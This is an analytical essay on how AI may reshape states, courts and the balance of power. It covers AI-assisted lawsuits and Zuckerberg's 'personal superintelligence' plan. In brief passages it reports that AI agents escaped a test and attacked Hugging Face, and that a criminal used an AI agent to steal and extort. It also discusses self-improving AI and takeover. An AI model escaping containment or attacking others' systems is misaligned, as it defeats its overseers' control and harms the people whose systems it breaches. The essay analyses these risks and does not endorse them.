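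Good rules could prevent some of this. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues for mediation between bargaining agents, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues for designing the rules of agent markets now. People may have to create these rules deliberately, even if agents start trading on their own. In experiments that *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes, agents with scarce resources began to exchange them and negotiate without any economic instructions.

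### Settled rights and someone to enforce them

In the noise dispute, the musician is £25 a month better off if the law starts from a right to make noise. Bargaining can't settle who starts with the right, because the neighbours can't trade it until they know who has it. Krier accepts this and leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics. He also concedes that bargaining favours the rich. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute her land cheaply because she needs cash, even if the pollution does her great harm. Krier suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of AI computing power. This would give the farmer a better negotiator, but she would still need the cash.

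Some people will also lie about what they want. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, the last one to agree can demand a very high price. Krier would have the homeowners enter their minimum prices privately and let software make one offer for the whole street. He would also tax people on the price they claim. At a rate of 2%, someone who says her objection is worth £10 million would owe £200,000 a year.

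These rules would discourage wild claims but couldn't remove the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. Faster negotiation doesn't change this, because people still have a reason to hide what they would accept.

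Someone also has to enforce the bargain. Software could hold the neighbours' £10 and release it at the end of a quiet month, but if the musician denies having played, someone has to decide who is right. Krier gives this job to the state. He also wants the state to forbid some acts, since nobody can put a price on a released pathogen. But no outside court can make the state keep a bargain, which Acemoglu has called the political version of Coase's problem.

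Bargaining by agents is therefore in tension with Hammond's other mechanisms. New groups would make many more agreements and have many more disputes, so they would need courts most just when AI-assisted lawsuits were overwhelming the courts. Groups can sometimes enforce their own rules, as did the communities documented by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom that successfully managed shared fisheries and forests. But a new coalition of strangers lacks the long acquaintance that helps a fishing village keep its members honest. If a private organisation became strong enough to enforce rules on everyone in a district, it would effectively be a government. Hammond himself argues that, without a dramatic change in technology, small private jurisdictions would merge or conquer one another until large states reappeared.

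### What printing weakened and strengthened

Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he says led to civil wars and then to the modern nation-state. His main example, in the first part of *AI and Leviathan*, is the English Civil War. Printing helped religious dissenters find one another, and he writes that Parliament's control of the press all but collapsed in 1643.

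The date is wrong. Control of printing collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had enforced it. The flood of pamphlets therefore began before the fighting did in 1642, which helps Hammond's case. But the new authorities were trying to restore control within two years. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, which provoked John Milton to write *Areopagitica*, his defence of unlicensed printing.

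There is better evidence that printing weakened the Catholic Church. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that European cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Presses may have gone to cities that were already open to new ideas, so he isolated the effect of printing by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had built his press. The Church used printing too. Gutenberg's first printed works included indulgences, the certificates of forgiveness whose sale later angered Martin Luther.

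Printing also strengthened governments. Bullock and colleagues argue that it improved record-keeping, which helped make more centralised states possible. They cite a study by Jeremiah Dittmar, but it is about the growth of cities and so offers only indirect evidence about government. A simpler example is the government's own paper, the Oxford Gazette of 1665, which Hammond calls the first regularly published English newspaper. The Knight Institute's essay cites a longer-term effect described by Benedict Anderson and Ernest Gellner, in which print and schooling helped millions of strangers see themselves as one public. This may have stabilised democracies as well as some autocracies.

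All this took a long time. Luther began his protest almost 70 years after Gutenberg's invention, and the English Civil War began about 190 years after it. It is hard to say how much printing contributed to the war, because so much else had changed by then. King Charles I had also quarrelled with Parliament over taxes and fought a war against the Scots. AI is spreading much faster than printing did, so its effects could come sooner. But the history of printing gives little reason to think that states would recover that much faster too, because people would still have to agree on new laws.

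### What railways and the telegraph did for the state

Hammond reports a closer test of transaction-cost theory, a study of the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Before the railway and the telegraph, politicians in Washington could hardly check what distant officials were doing, so they kept the bureaucracy small and relied on people they trusted personally. The new networks reached different places at different times, which let the economists separate the effect of these networks from nationwide changes. They found that the bureaucracy grew as monitoring became easier.

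The telegraph made it easier for anyone to coordinate over long distances, but it also made it easier for the government to manage its own staff, and the government grew. AI can monitor officials far more closely than a telegraph operator could, so it might enlarge the state for the same reason.

Hammond replies that he expects AI to spread faster through the private sector, and that the American constitution limits what the government may monitor. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so prosecutors couldn't make a suspect take an AI lie detector test. The constitution doesn't limit private employers in this way. A federal law forbids most of them to use lie detectors, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it once a test needed only an ordinary video of an employee's face. If he is right, much of the power that comes from cheaper monitoring would go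 to employers and landlords, who are already better organised than their workers and tenants.

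## How courts, agencies and other institutions are coping

Hammond expects AI to weaken institutions by removing the effort that used to limit demands on them. If this is happening, the offices that receive lawsuits, job applications and software bug reports should be among the first to show signs of it.

### How a small increase can cause a long delay

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

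W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the office can handle in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If 90 cases arrive each day, a case takes 0.1 day on average. If 99 arrive, it takes a full day, so 10% more cases make the delay ten times as long. If more than 100 arrive, the office falls further behind every day.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a constant average rate, that the office handles them one at a time in order, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real offices can put urgent cases first, reject weak ones quickly or read less carefully. But the model shows why a modest rise in demand can cause long delays at an office with little spare capacity.

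It also shows that delays can take a long time to build up. If the office starts with no backlog, the delay gets close to its long-run average within a couple of weeks when 90 cases arrive each day, but takes more than a year to do so when 99 arrive. Until then, the office appears to be coping better than it is.

### Federal lawsuits without lawyers

The best before-and-after counts come from the US federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, an average of 23,210 new cases a year, about 11% of the total, involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, 41,490 did, or 16.8%. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

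Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

The rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers may have causes other than AI. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who notes that consumer debt and defaults have also grown. Such lawsuits rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. But in 2025 they were 79% above their earlier average, so economic hardship alone seems unlikely to explain the increase.

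*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares prisoners with other people in the same courts, because prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Across 89 districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among other people than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The difference could also reflect economic troubles that affect people outside prison more than those inside. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI.

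*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in federal lawsuits by people without lawyers. If the old rate had continued, about a third of the recent suits would not have been filed. But in the areas where the increase was especially large, only 13.9% of complaints written without a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. Either the method misses many complaints that involved AI, for instance because people use AI for advice and then write the complaint themselves, or AI explains only part of the rise.

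Researchers have only just begun to measure AI use in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

### More work but no longer delays

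The average federal case now also creates more work. By mid-2025, a case involving someone without a lawyer had an average of 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first six months, up from 16.9 before AI. There were also more such cases, so their total entries per court rose by 158%. Lawyers are producing more documents too, and the average for their cases rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5.

Yet Shah and Levy found that cases finished about as quickly as they had before the pandemic, and with similar results. Judges dismissed 63% of the cases that ended within six months, compared with about 60% before, and people without lawyers still won outright less than 1% of the time. If the new lawsuits were mostly nonsense, we would expect judges to dismiss a much larger share of them.

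The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be spending less time on each document. The delays may also not have appeared yet, since these figures end in 2025 and the number of lawsuits is still growing. In New Jersey's federal court, filings by people without lawyers in the first 11 months of 2026 were more than 80% higher than in 2024, according to Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*.

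People who use AI to bring lawsuits are making the courts more important in one respect, because many of them would once have dropped their disputes. The lawsuits that Hammond predicted have arrived, but there is little sign so far that people are leaving the courts for private arbitration. Courts would lose their power to coordinate people if their decisions came too late to matter or people stopped obeying them.

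### How judges have responded

Only Congress can create new federal judgeships, and it last added a large number in 1990. According to Shah and Levy, official guidance also forbids federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Judges have therefore mostly tried to limit incoming filings.

In *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, Thubron describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint a court dismissed in less than a month. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he filed a typed complaint and 50 further documents. Court staff had to process every one before the judge dismissed the case again. The judge then ordered that anything else the man sent be "shredded without any additional notice".

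Some states keep lists of people who repeatedly file meritless lawsuits. Law360 reports that California has added more than twice as many names in 2026 as it did in 2022, and Texas nearly three times as many. These lists can stop a persistent individual, but they probably won't reduce the total number of lawsuits much, because Shah and Levy's preliminary analysis suggests that most of the growth comes from new people rather than the same people suing more often.

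Judges disagree about how much of a problem AI-written filings from people without lawyers are. Judge Wilson, who sits in a Washington state court, used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer, and says they can now file ten in 20 minutes. In the federal court in Washington, D.C., people without lawyers account for nearly a third of this year's civil cases. But its chief judge, James Boasberg, has not noticed a significant increase in his own workload, and he finds their documents somewhat more coherent than before. In Pennsylvania, Judge Wendy Beetlestone has seen plaintiffs submit AI-written replies that explain why she should dismiss their own case.

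Some courts are trying out AI for debt cases and routine tasks. Shah and Levy suggest that federal judges could use AI assistance too, or that simple cases could go to lower courts. They also warn about government agencies, which are often defendants in the types of cases that have grown most. Suing an agency now costs less, but the agency's lawyers still need as long to reply.

### Magazines, employers and programmers

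A private organisation that receives too many submissions can stop accepting them for a while, but a federal court cannot do the same with new cases. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed submissions in February 2023, when AI-written stories pushed them to five times their usual number, and reopened them the next month.

Employers have to keep accepting applications, but they can stop paying attention to what applicants write. The New York Times reported in 2025 that people were submitting 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied a website for freelancers, where employers had preferred workers who wrote tailored applications. That preference disappeared once AI could write them for anyone. They estimated that if employers could learn nothing from written applications, they would hire the most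 able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Scientists who review one another's papers have a similar problem. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 15,671 in 2024, though the field was also growing quickly for other reasons. Reviewers have also turned to AI. The company Pangram, whose detector Shah and Levy used, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large conference. Using AI can help reviewers keep up, but authors who expected an expert's opinion get an AI's instead.

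Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. From 2019, his project paid people who reported security flaws. More than 15% of the reports used to be correct, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were, and he stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. By April, he said good reports had largely replaced the worthless ones, but handling them still took him hours a day. Ending the payments probably discouraged people who only wanted money, but AI had also become better at finding real flaws. Even accurate reports can overload the people who have to act on them.

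Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before language models existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. The commission repealed the rules anyway, since it doesn't have to count comments as votes.

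Officials can now use AI to read replies to public consultations. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation, and it found nearly the same themes as officials had. Such tools let officials handle a large number of replies, but they don't show whether a real person holds the opinion in each one.

In most of these cases, the effort required had also shown that someone was serious. An organisation can instead require a fee, an identity check or a personal recommendation, but these also keep out honest people who are poor or have no connections. That is a bigger drawback for a court than for a magazine, because a court is supposed to hear everyone.

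### Whether adopting AI weakens institutions from within

Hammond wants governments to adopt AI so that they can keep up with everyone else. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that adopting AI damages institutions, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared rules and habits of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital. They think AI's design would cause this harm even if nobody misused the technology.

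They describe three ways this happens, one of which is the loss of expertise. An experienced official who hands her work to an AI falls out of practice and has less to teach her successor. Staff gradually forget how to do the job even if the AI does it correctly, and somebody has to find and fix any mistakes it makes.

AI also hides decisions that people ought to make openly. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. She doesn't know which rule the software applied, so she can't argue that the rule is unfair, and nothing prompts the insurer's staff to reconsider it.

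Finally, Hartzog and Silbey think that AI isolates people. They argue that colleagues come to share a purpose by working together and disagreeing, and that they do less of both when each of them consults a machine.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote the best-known reply to Hartzog and Silbey. In a summary reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to be comparing AI with courts and universities as these ought to work, whereas real ones are often slow, expensive and hard to understand. He adds that for someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect advice from an AI is usually no advice at all. Perlman discloses that Claude helped him draft the reply.

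The court figures partly support Perlman. People without lawyers rarely win, but the number who reached a settlement within six months rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 in mid-2025. Many of them presumably got something they wouldn't have got otherwise. But this is evidence about people who use AI to approach an institution, and Hartzog and Silbey worry mainly about AI making decisions inside one.

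Their claim that AI can only look backwards because it depends on existing data is weaker. It is a fair criticism of a program that predicts crimes from old records, but less so of an agent that can run an experiment and learn from the result. Their point about expertise seems the strongest, and it is supported by evidence that doctors got worse at detecting tumours after working with AI. We could test it in a tax or benefits office by switching the AI off for a week and checking whether the staff could still decide cases and explain their decisions.

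The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, thinks AI may be speeding up a decline in institutions that had already begun. People had been losing trust in them for years, and their members had become less willing to accept their rules and hierarchies. If the decline continues, it will be hard to tell how much of it is due to AI.

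### AI in government and large firms

Governments report that they are adopting AI quickly. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. But an agency can list a small trial as a use, so the count doesn't show how much work AI does or how well it does it.

Law firms provide a better test of whether AI weakens large organisations, because they mostly sell expertise, which AI makes cheaper. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that clients are doing more of the work themselves. About 29% of American lawyers in private employment worked outside the legal industry in 2024, almost the same share as in 2019. AI may not yet be reliable enough to change this. In a test of complex legal work in October 2026, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

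The largest law firms did well. Their revenue grew by 13% in 2025, although they billed almost no more hours. Cheaper firms had stronger growth in demand, so the expensive ones may have lost some ordinary work and raised their prices for the rest. Zhang and colleagues show why this can be profitable. In the simplest version of their model, the best markup over the cost of an hour's work is

1 / s

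where s is the average share of work the firm loses when it raises its hourly rate by $1. Suppose this would cost a firm 0.1% of its difficult work and 0.3% of its routine work. If it does equal amounts of both, s is 0.2% and the best markup is $500. If cheaper rivals with AI take most of the routine work, so that it makes up only a fifth of what remains, s falls to 0.14% and the best markup rises to about $714.

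Zhang and colleagues note that much of this movement between firms began before generative AI, so AI can't be its only cause. Still, the results don't fit the idea that cheap expertise quickly makes large organisations fail. A famous firm can lose work and still earn more if some clients want its judgement and reputation.

### Making AI companies comply

Governments can still force AI companies to change their products. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to create sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI restricted the feature within days, and both countries later restored access, but Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still sometimes produced such images. American export controls also made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for a time.

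Legislators have also begun to regulate AI development. Since January 2026, a California law has required the developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, a small sum for companies worth hundreds of billions. The law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do rather than slow down.

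These cases suggest that a government can act quickly against a product when it can identify the company and cut off its customers. They provide less evidence about whether it can control what the company does with unreleased models, where a takeover would probably start.

### Grading Hammond's forecasts

Hammond's forecasts for 2024 to 2027 appear in the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023. The forecast period has about a year left, so the verdicts below could still change. The figure for web articles comes from Graphite, a marketing company that ran an AI-text detector on a large sample.

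| What Hammond forecast | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces the vast majority of internet content | AI wrote about half of new web articles by late 2024, and the share then levelled off | Too high so far |
| News media and Hollywood lead the fight against AI | The New York Times sued OpenAI, and Disney sued Midjourney but later licensed characters to OpenAI | Mostly right |
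| Businesses automate routine work, with effects like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Many businesses use AI, but it hasn't clearly caused a general wave of job cuts | Half right |
| Weak AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, but did not spread from computer to computer like a worm | Close |
| Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications | Governments restrict chip exports and subsidise data centres, but companies still own most of them | Wrong so far |
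| Websites restrict access to keep out bots | Cloudflare, which serves a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025 | Right |
| Science starts to accelerate | AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic, but the evidence for other sciences is thinner | Partly right |

Some of these assessments depend on how literally we read Hammond. He compared the escaped agents to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across much of the early internet in 1988. The Hugging Face attack was less widespread, but the agents coordinated in ways the worm could not. He also called the agents "weakly agentic", which seems too modest for agents that could break into another company's systems.

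His predictions about AI and private companies have been more accurate than those about governments. He expected governments to take over computing within four years, and also assumed that the American government would barely change. But most governments have left computing to private companies.

Hammond predicted that courts would become overloaded between 2032 and 2035, so the rise in lawsuits has begun well ahead of his schedule. But he also expected most of the consequences in those years, including agencies that can enforce only a small fraction of their rules and a shift to private arbitration, so his record up to 2026 gives little indication of whether he is right about them.

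## Whether wide access to AI keeps power spread out

Giving everyone AI seems like the obvious way to stop a few people, or one machine, from dominating the rest. Mark Zuckerberg makes the fullest case for this in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026. In a 2025 letter, he promised everyone a personal superintelligence. He now also argues that spreading superintelligence widely is the safest course and protects people from AI itself as well as from companies and governments.

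### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what makes a good life, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He also argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in democracies. He concludes that every person should have a superintelligent agent that pursues that person's goals. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is that leading AI companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check them.

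His point about values is true, but it isn't enough to show that we should avoid a single superintelligence. A country's courts apply one body of law to people who disagree about nearly everything, and most of those people prefer this to having no courts. A single AI that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone wouldn't have to decide what a good life is. His stronger reason is that nothing could check a single superintelligence if it went wrong.

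Giving everyone an agent also doesn't resolve their disagreements. Somebody still has to set the rules and enforce them, as in the noise dispute between neighbours. The democracies that Zuckerberg takes as his model keep the peace this way, rather than by making sure citizens are equally well armed.

### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she could win cases she deserved to lose. If everybody had one, he says, courts would decide more fairly than they do now, when one side often has much better lawyers than the other.

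Economists often model such contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the two sides spend x and y, and each pound buys an amount a of legal work, the chance that the side spending x wins is

ax / (ax + ay)

In this model, AI makes each pound of legal spending more effective for both sides equally, so their chances of winning don't change. A landlord who spends £9,000 against a tenant's £1,000 wins 90% of the time, however good AI lawyers become.

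A defender of Zuckerberg could reply that a case can only be argued so well. In a simple eviction, once both sides have found every relevant law and fact, spending more doesn't help and the judge decides on the merits. Cheap AI would then help the tenant more than the landlord, whose lawyers were already close to the limit. In a dispute that depends on a million documents, the limit is much higher and the richer side would probably keep its advantage. Meta plans to give away a basic version of its agent and auction extra computing power, so everyone would have access to legal help, but some would have more than others.

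The example also depends on a neutral judge who has time to hear the case and whose decision both sides obey, and few other conflicts have such a judge.

### Attackers and defenders of computer systems

Zuckerberg's next example is computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, which would make all systems safer. He adds that companies such as Hugging Face relied on open models to make repairs when dealing with recent security incidents.

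An attacker needs only one flaw, whereas the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has n serious flaws, and its owner has a chance q of repairing each one before an attacker finds it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that none is left for the attacker is

q^n

If a program has 50 flaws and each has a 99% chance of being repaired in time, the program has a 61% chance of being safe. If better AI raises the chance of repairing each flaw to 99.9%, the program has a 95% chance of being safe. The number of flaws is finite and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired, so strong AI could eventually favour the defender, as Zuckerberg expects.

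The years before that could be dangerous. Criminals can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a hospital may need months to install a security fix, and it can't get one at all if the maker of its scanner has gone out of business. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this problem. He proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can fix critical systems before the public gets the same capability. He also writes that society must ensure defenders always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check. Equal access wouldn't achieve this, because defenders would need better access than everybody else, at least for a while.

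### When one success is enough

Some attacks would be catastrophic even if they succeeded only once. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He asked what would happen if people drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

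His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Before they did the research, physicists didn't know that real bombs would need materials that are hard to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, cities might not have survived, because in a population of millions somebody would have used one.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He thinks the world is vulnerable because states can't reliably prevent crimes, no one can make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even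 if they suffered greatly for it. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that AI gave all eight billion people the means to attempt such an attack, that one person in 100 million tried each year, and that each attempt had a 1% chance of success. There would be 80 attempts a year and a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. If only one person in a hundred had the means, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.8%. If everyone had the means but better defences cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.1%, the chance would be about 8%. Either restricting access or improving defences can greatly reduce the danger, even if nobody knows who the attackers are.

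People with equally capable AI do not check one another when one of them wants to release a virus. A neighbour's AI agent can't recall the virus once it is out, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter someone who is willing to die.

Zuckerberg treats biological attacks separately, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control dangerous materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He writes that the strategy should change if harmful examples start to appear. The technology journalist Casey Newton objects in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon* that this offers no answer to "a harm we can’t iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé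 works at Anthropic, is right that waiting for examples works only if society can survive the first one. Decades with few attacks are reassuring, but for most of that time an attacker needed years of training, and AI might make some of that training unnecessary.

### What AI has given novices and criminals so far

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices perform biology tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted practical tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

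AI made no clear difference to whether people could do the whole job. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most of all in growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but this could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models for those participants, but it doesn't rule out a doubling in their chance of success.

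Models had already done very well on written biology tests, so the result shows that such tests can overstate how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026 or an attacker with more than a summer to practise. It also doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who might gain more because they can tell which advice is good.

Crime that needs only a computer has no such practical barrier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. The agent let one person do what had previously taken a team, by helping to break into the networks, choose what to steal and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

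Anthropic could detect this because the agent ran on its servers, and it banned the accounts. It could have done neither if the criminal had run an open-weight model on his own hardware. This lack of outside control is the main safety risk of open-weight models. It is also their main political benefit, because a government that dislikes a user's opinions can't have the model switched off.

### Defensive acceleration

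Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for a way to reduce such dangers without the surveillance that Bostrom's argument seems to require. Bostrom described a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He acknowledged that a tyrant could misuse such a system.

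In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove germs from a room, sewage tests can reveal an outbreak early, and programmers can prove mathematically that software lacks certain flaws. These work without anyone having to decide who is trustworthy, and owning an air filter doesn't give anyone power over their neighbours. In the calculation above, this approach corresponds to cutting each attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%.

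Defences are slow to build, however. Filters protect a city only once most of its shared buildings have them, and each owner who buys them gets just part of the benefit, so owners will buy too few unless governments help. Some attacks may also have no affordable defence. The order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal, because a filter that comes two years after the attack is no use. Buterin and Zuckerberg both want better defences, but they differ most over this order. Zuckerberg warns that a policy delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk, although he accepts longer delays when American companies are far enough ahead.

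Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralisation, but he doesn't rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if superintelligence seemed close and dangerous. Large AI chips would need approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would work for every chip or for none, so no country could exempt its own.

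### Balance against AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg addresses the takeover argument near the end of his essay, where he concedes that a self-improving AI system could become the single superintelligence he wants to avoid. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. He imagines a self-improving system that gets 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If it ran on 1% of the world's chips, it would match or slightly exceed the other 99%.

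He sees some hope in several companies reaching this point together, since their systems might check one another, but he doubts that anyone can count on an AI that people don't direct. His solution is for companies like Meta to build enough data centres to devote a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals and still have enough left for self-improvement to stay competitive.

His own figures show the weakness of this plan. Suppose Meta gives 10% of its computing power to a self-improving system and 90% to its users. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient and the users' agents don't improve, the system will have about 92% of Meta's effective computing power. The users keep their majority only if Meta passes on each improvement almost at once. Meta would then have little time to test the improvements, and a hidden fault in one would reach billions of people.

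Zuckerberg also argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so wide adoption would show that companies had learned how to make AI serve its users. But everyday use doesn't show what an agent would do once it could seize power, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can safely test that. A billion copies of one model also don't provide independent evidence, as the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack showed.

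### Access without control

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's aim but disagrees with his plan. His main objection, according to a round-up of reactions written with the help of Claude (Shimabukuro, 2026), is that power can be balanced among a system's users without any of them having power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's terms, people have access but Meta keeps the power, which Goertzel compares to owning a house in a company town.

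Brandtzaeg (2026), a media researcher at the University of Oslo, makes a similar point in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*. He calls the result an illusion of decentralisation, because whoever owns the data centres still decides which models exist, what they cost and how far people can adapt them. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, notes that five companies, including Meta, already own two-thirds of the world's computing power.

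Zuckerberg has partial answers. He promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information, much as it can't read WhatsApp messages. This would protect users from surveillance, but Meta could still change every agent with a single update. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and check that each release meets them. But he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

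To pay for all this, Meta would auction extra computing power, which Zuckerberg says will direct it to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Brandtzaeg replies that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power instead of need. A trading firm that can earn £50 from an hour of computing will outbid a tenant who can spare £5, even if she would use the hour to keep her home. Those who can't pay get the free version. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI manifesto runs into reality* warns that if advertisers fund that version, they could pay to have the assistant steer people towards their products. The assistant would then have the divided loyalties that Stocker and Lehr describe.

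Open-weight models would leave people with copies that Meta can't change. Shimabukuro reports that Meta released an open model small enough for a personal computer on the day of the essay. But the essay commits the company only to releasing "some" open models, and people with copies still depend on Meta for the next generation. The Week's *Meta* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who thinks Meta has no all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Yank-Jacobs reports that Meta's October model, Muse Wonder, ranked among the most capable, so Lee's explanation may soon be tested. If Meta openly releases models that could give it a lead over its rivals, his explanation will seem too cynical.

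Brandtzaeg's broader criticism is that individual agents can't replace the shared institutions through which people deal with pandemics, climate change and war. He also fears that people who turn to an agent for advice and company will lose the acquaintances who used to provide them. This may leave people with less power as well as lonelier, since tenants who know one another, for example, can organise more easily. But an agent that introduces a tenant to her neighbours would have the opposite effect, so much depends on what the agents are for.

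### AI and the value of local knowledge

Even if everyone had a private and loyal agent, power might still concentrate, because AI could change what the powerful need from everybody else. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig describe one way this could happen in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). Their title refers to a 1945 essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. He wrote that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places. A shopkeeper knows that the school fair is on Saturday, and no ministry could collect millions of such facts in time to use them. Letting her decide is therefore more efficient.

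Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this reason for decentralisation in two ways. It can turn what people know from experience into data that others can use, and it lets whoever is at the centre process far more data. Suppose a shop manager's local knowledge is worth £300 a week, while ordering from headquarters saves £200 a week through bulk buying. The chain does better by leaving the orders to her. If AI gives headquarters two-thirds of her knowledge, worth £200 a week, central ordering is worth £400 a week in total, and the chain takes the decision away from her.

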